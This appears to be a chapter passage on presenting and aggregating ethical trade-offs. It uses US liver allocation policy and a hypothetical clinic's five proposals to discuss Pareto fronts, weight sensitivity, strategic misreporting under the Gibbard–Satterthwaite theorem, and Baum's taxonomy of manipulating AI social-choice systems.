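However the clinic's staff decide, someone else, such as a hospital board, may have to approve the decision or answer for it. The board needs to see what each proposal gives up and to check whether an equally reasonable analysis would have led to a different choice. Analysts of liver allocation in the United States faced the same task on a much larger scale.

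### Liver allocation in the United States

A donated liver deteriorates in transit, so livers arrive in worse condition if each one goes to the sickest patient in the country. Offering livers to nearby patients first avoids long journeys but makes a patient's chances depend on where they live. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated seven families of rules for balancing these two concerns. They varied the settings within each family to produce what Wang describes as hundreds of policies.

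In one family, the most urgent category of patients near the donor hospital comes first, and everybody else gets a score:

score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 400 nautical miles away, and another has an urgency of 30 and is 100 miles away. The first leads by 5 points but is 300 miles further away, so she gets the liver if λ, the number of urgency points a mile is worth, is below 5/300, or 1/60. Running the simulation with many values of λ and plotting the outcomes gives a trade-off curve. Policymakers can then compare the deaths and travel that each value leads to, instead of choosing λ in the abstract.

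Bertsimas and colleagues simulated each policy 20 times, using patient and organ records from 2010 and 2011, and averaged the results. They recorded deaths before and after transplant, travel distance and time, the share of livers transported by air, and how much the typical severity of illness at transplant varied between areas. They also broke down deaths and transplants by age, gender and race, which a national total would have hidden. For comparison, they included the policy then in force and several earlier proposals.

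The curves show which policies others dominate. As Wang notes, the researchers left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

In February 2020, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, replaced regions with "acuity circles". Livers now go first to very sick patients within certain distances of the donor hospital. According to EMJ's *Population Size Affects Liver Transplant Waiting List Outcomes*, critics object that fixed-size circles ignore how many people live in them. Wood, VanDerwerken and colleagues (2023), in *Logistical burden of offers and allocation inefficiency in circle-based liver allocation*, warn that circles might also involve more transplant centres in placing each liver.

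In a review of US practice, the liver specialist David Goldberg credits successive changes in liver allocation policy with earlier transplants for sicker patients and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation* estimates that acuity circles lead to more refused offers and less benefit per transplant than the previous policy, with about the same geographic equity. Its model accounts for changes in patients' willingness to accept an offer when the policy changes, and it predicted past behaviour better than the existing simulator. A trade-off curve can therefore misplace a policy if the simulation incorrectly predicts how people will respond to it.

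The OPTN plans to replace the circles too. OPTN (2023) explains that under the current system, even a very urgent patient in a lower class may have to wait behind everyone in a higher one. This is the familiar drawback of lexical priority. The planned system, called continuous distribution, adds up points for factors such as urgency, blood type and distance. The OPTN's board set this goal in 2018, and OPTN (2024) was still asking for public comments on the design. Lungs moved to such a system in March 2023.

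*Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* compares one possible points system with acuity circles, the current policy. Over three simulated years, the points system reduced deaths from 7,771 to 7,679 and the average distance livers travelled from 273 to 264 nautical miles, so it dominates acuity circles on these two measures. But livers for the most urgent patients travelled further, and other outcomes only stayed close to their current values, so both policies might be on the Pareto front if more criteria were included.

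The gain of 92 lives is about 31 a year. Bertsimas and colleagues report a much larger effect from changing how doctors measure urgency. Their machine-learning score, which predicts who will die or leave the waiting list within three months, prevented an average of 418 simulated deaths a year under the older district policy. The two figures come from different simulations with different starting points, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is a reason for policymakers to examine the scores at least as carefully as the rule that combines them.

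Even an accurate curve shows only what would happen if people followed the policy. Guts and Growth's *Fairness Lost* quotes a press report which found that officials had skipped patients on the waiting list in nearly 20% of deceased-donor transplants across all organs, six times as often as a few years earlier.

### Helping people choose from a front

A table is enough to present the trade-offs among four proposals. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for longer lists, which can run to hundreds of options with only five criteria.

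A parallel coordinates plot is a common way to show the trade-offs. It has one vertical axis per criterion and one line per option, which crosses each axis at the option's score. It shows all the scores at once, but the lines soon become hard to follow. Scatter plots of two criteria at a time are easier to read, but their number grows quickly, from 3 plots for three criteria to 21 for seven. Some tools compress many criteria into a two- or three-dimensional picture, which usually distorts the distances between options.

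Designers often reduce the clutter by highlighting the best option on each criterion. In the clinic, this would highlight A, C and E but not B. Osika and colleagues warn that such extreme options may not be the most suitable.

Interactive maps let people look at part of the front at a time. One kind plots two criteria against each other and draws the front for each level of a third, like contour lines. Sliders set minimum scores on any other criteria, and the map can handle up to about eight criteria in total. If the clinic plotted welfare against fairness and put rights on a slider, raising the minimum rights score would remove A first and then E.

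Another approach is to group similar options and show one from each group. The result depends on what counts as similar. B is closest to D by score, since D is one point lower on everything. But B is closer to C in what the clinic would do, because both reserve medicine for patients with promises. Osika and colleagues describe a method that looks for groups whose members are similar in both ways. Anyone presenting the groups should at least say which kind of similarity they used.

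In *Ethics-by-design*, Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) built a tool for both experts and people without technical training to explore the outcomes of transplant policies. Most other tools assume an expert user, according to Osika and colleagues, and how to support a group such as a city council is largely an open question.

### Asking for preferences step by step

A tool can ask questions to narrow down the front instead of showing all of it. The OPTN has tried this with the public. In 2023 it shared the results of a "values prioritization exercise" and asked for further views on urgency, survival after transplant and geographic equity, according to its update on the points system (OPTN, 2023).

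The answers are useful only if the tool's assumptions fit the person answering. Suppose a tool is built on the assumption that the clinic's director has some set of weights in mind, and she says she prefers B, the compromise, to E. Under that assumption, her weight on rights must be above 0.5. The tool therefore recommends C, which wins under any such weighting but has the lowest welfare score, instead of the compromise she chose.

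If the tool then offers her B or C and she chooses B again, no set of weights fits her answers. Many programs would treat one answer as a mistake. A better program would report that a weighted sum can't represent her view and offer a rule such as maximin.

People may also not have settled preferences before the questions begin. Osika and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often form their preferences as they choose, influenced by the context. This is a reason to show them the trade-offs before they commit to weights, but it also means that the presentation can shape the preferences it is supposed to reveal.

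### Saying what each option gives up

A score of 4 on rights means little to a board member who has never seen the scale. It helps to compare two proposals directly and explain the practical difference. For example, if the clinic chooses E over B, more patients benefit and poorer districts get a share, but the clinic breaks promises it would have kept under B.

Some researchers generate such explanations automatically. One method in the survey by Osika and colleagues uses SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from its inputs, to produce rules about which objectives conflict. Osika and colleagues say this research is at an early stage, and that nobody has established how the explanations affect decisions, for better or worse.

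The evidence on charts is also limited. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of what decision-makers need, and much of the work relies on researchers' assumptions or anecdotes. One exception, by Bianchi Dy and colleagues, tested the four most popular charts and found a limit to how many criteria a person can consider at once. Bare numbers can also mislead people, as they seem to have done in the compromise experiment by Moore and colleagues.

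The options shown also affect the choice, as the coin toss did in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney questions. Their order can matter too, at least for some of the language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested. It is uncertain how much order influences people reading a Pareto front, but the clinic can easily shuffle the proposals for each board member and avoid highlighting any of them. If the board members agree on the same proposal regardless of the order they see, the order probably didn't determine their choice.

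### Comparing ethical frameworks without a verdict

Some tools compare ethical frameworks without issuing a verdict. EeVA (Milford et al., 2026) compares ten frameworks. *MTEST11* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes a similar comparison across eleven traditions, including utilitarianism, deontology and Rawlsian justice, using a set of questions for each.

One argument for this approach is that people rarely follow a single framework strictly. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) recommends using frameworks as tools for discussion instead. They can slow a decision down and help people see which parts of an argument they accept. Two board members who disagree about E may find that they agree on its benefits and disagree only about how binding the clinic's promises are.

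In ADEPT, described on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog, a committee of AI personas, such as a Kantian, a utilitarian and a disability rights advocate, debates and votes on a hard medical decision. In the test case, the committee chose between four rules for allocating ventilators. The system stores every prompt, reply and vote, so anyone can replay the debate and see which argument came before a persona changed its position. This makes the decision much easier to check than a single model's answer.

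A comparison that leaves out the verdict can still be biased. If six of ten frameworks judge actions mainly by their consequences, a reader who counts them will see a majority for whatever has the best consequences. This is the same problem as duplicated evaluators, except that the reader does the counting. The clinic also still has to allocate its medicine. A tool without a verdict leaves that choice to a person, which is often appropriate, but somebody still has to record the reasons.

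### Testing the weights

A common way to test a weighted sum is to try every possible set of weights and report how often each proposal wins. We can do this by hand for the clinic by drawing a triangle in which each point is a set of weights and each corner gives all the weight to one evaluator.

A wins near the welfare corner until a third of the weight has moved to rights or a quarter to fairness, when E overtakes it. Its region is a small triangle with two sides 1/3 and 1/4 as long as those of the full triangle, so it covers 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 of the area, or 8.3%. C wins near the rights corner until half the weight has moved to welfare or 5/9 to fairness, so its region covers 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18 of the area, or 27.8%. E wins in the remaining 63.9%.

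| Proposal | Share of weightings it wins | Average gap behind the winner | Largest gap behind the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3% | 1.82 | 7 |
| B | 0% | 1.16 | 3 |
| C | 27.8% | 1.82 | 6 |
| E | 63.9% | 0.49 | 5 |

Maximin selects B, but a board that saw only the first column of figures would probably drop it at once. The other columns show that B is never more than three points behind the winner, while each of the other proposals can fall at least five behind. B also comes second under 62.9% of the weightings and third under the rest, so it is never last.

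The 63.9% is the share of weightings that E wins, not the probability that E is the right choice. It assumes all weightings are equally likely, including those that almost ignore one evaluator. If each evaluator must have a weight of at least 0.2, E wins 90% of the weightings, C wins 10% and A wins none.

Near-copies also distort the shares. Suppose somebody submits E′, which scores 8.1 on welfare, 4 on rights and 7.9 on fairness. It beats E whenever welfare has more weight than fairness, so E's share falls from 63.9% to 35.4%, even though the clinic would do almost the same thing under either proposal. Reporting the gaps avoids most of this problem, because E would score at most 0.1 below E′.

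### When evaluators misreport their scores

So far the evaluators have scored honestly. But the rights evaluator prefers B to E and could get B chosen by giving E a lower score than it deserves.

| Scores | A | B | C | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 16 | 18 | 16 | 20 | E |
| The rights evaluator gives E a 1 instead of a 4 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 17 | B |
| The rights evaluator gives C a 10 and the rest 0 | 14 | 12 | 17 | 16 | C |
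| Every evaluator gives its favourite a 10 and the rest 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | A, C and E tie |

If the rights evaluator lies more boldly, its favourite, C, wins. B also drops off the Pareto front, because E dominates it once both have a 0 on rights. If the other evaluators lie in the same way, the totals only count first choices, and the compromise scores 0.

Maximin can also be manipulated. The rights evaluator makes C the winner by giving B and E a 0, since C's lowest score is 3 and A's is 2. This is easier than manipulating the sum, because one low score is enough to block a proposal.

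In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the problem is general. Suppose a rule picks exactly one winner for every possible combination of rankings, and at least three proposals can win. Then either the rule has a dictator, an evaluator whose favourite among those proposals always wins, or in some situation an evaluator can get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

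One proof starts from the assumption that nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Say X wins if an evaluator submits one ranking, and Y wins if it submits another while everyone else's stays the same. The first ranking must place X above Y, because otherwise an evaluator who sincerely held it would gain by submitting the second. By the same reasoning, the second must place Y above X. So the evaluator can change the winner from X to Y only by moving Y above X, and not just by moving other proposals. This is close to Arrow's independence condition. From such a rule we can construct a full ranking of the proposals that meets Arrow's other conditions except the ban on dictators, so Arrow's theorem implies that one evaluator is a dictator.

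Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the result, because Gibbard's version covers any procedure that doesn't use chance. The clinic could pick an evaluator at random and follow its top choice, so that no evaluator could gain by misreporting its ranking, but this would never choose B. Majority voting also removes any gain from misreporting when everyone's rankings are single-peaked, as they are at the clinic. The welfare and fairness evaluators both rank E above B and C, so the rights evaluator could only change the outcome to A, which it ranks last.

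The theorem shows only that an evaluator could gain by lying in some situation. Finding such a lie usually requires some idea of the other scores, so the staff should collect all the scores before showing anyone the totals. They can also ask a second evaluator to score E using the same written description of the rights scale. If the first evaluator gives it a 1 and the second a 4, someone should ask them why their scores differ.

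A language model prompted to score rights usually has no stake in the outcome, but the person who wrote the prompt may have. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that tactical voting is only one of many ways to bias a system that follows society's combined values. His taxonomy separates manipulating the system's design from manipulating the society it learns from:

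| | In the design | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views count | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| How the system learns their views | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How it combines them | Gerrymander | (none listed) |

A system that follows the values of everyone currently alive would, after a genocide, follow those of the survivors, so the right-hand column is less far-fetched than it may seem. Baum points out that such a system could give people an incentive to kill. At the clinic, the tricks in the middle column are more likely. Somebody could leave out the rights evaluator, prompt it to score "how rigidly the clinic sticks to old promises", or choose the aggregation rule after seeing the totals.

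Baum uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include good influences, such as teaching ethics, which also changes people's values. Designers therefore need a standard for which influences are acceptable. He argues that they can't get it from society's combined values, because manipulation changes those values. The clinic's staff would have to adopt rules about who may write prompts and submit proposals, and defend those rules on other grounds.

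### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can test the clinic's result by changing one thing at a time and recalculating. The staff should report every test they ran, including those that left E in first place, since otherwise a reader can't tell a stable result from an untested one. The table applies the checklist to the equal-weight sum.

| What to change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Leave out welfare | C wins |
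| | Leave out rights | E wins |
| | Leave out fairness | B, C and E tie |
| Scales | Double the welfare or fairness scores | E wins |
| | Double the rights scores | C wins |
| Proposal list | Remove A, B or C | E wins |
| Rule | Use maximin | B wins |
| Random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) | Rescore B and E, with each score equally likely to fall by 1, stay the same or rise by 1 | B overtakes E in 10.7% of cases and ties with it in 12.3% |
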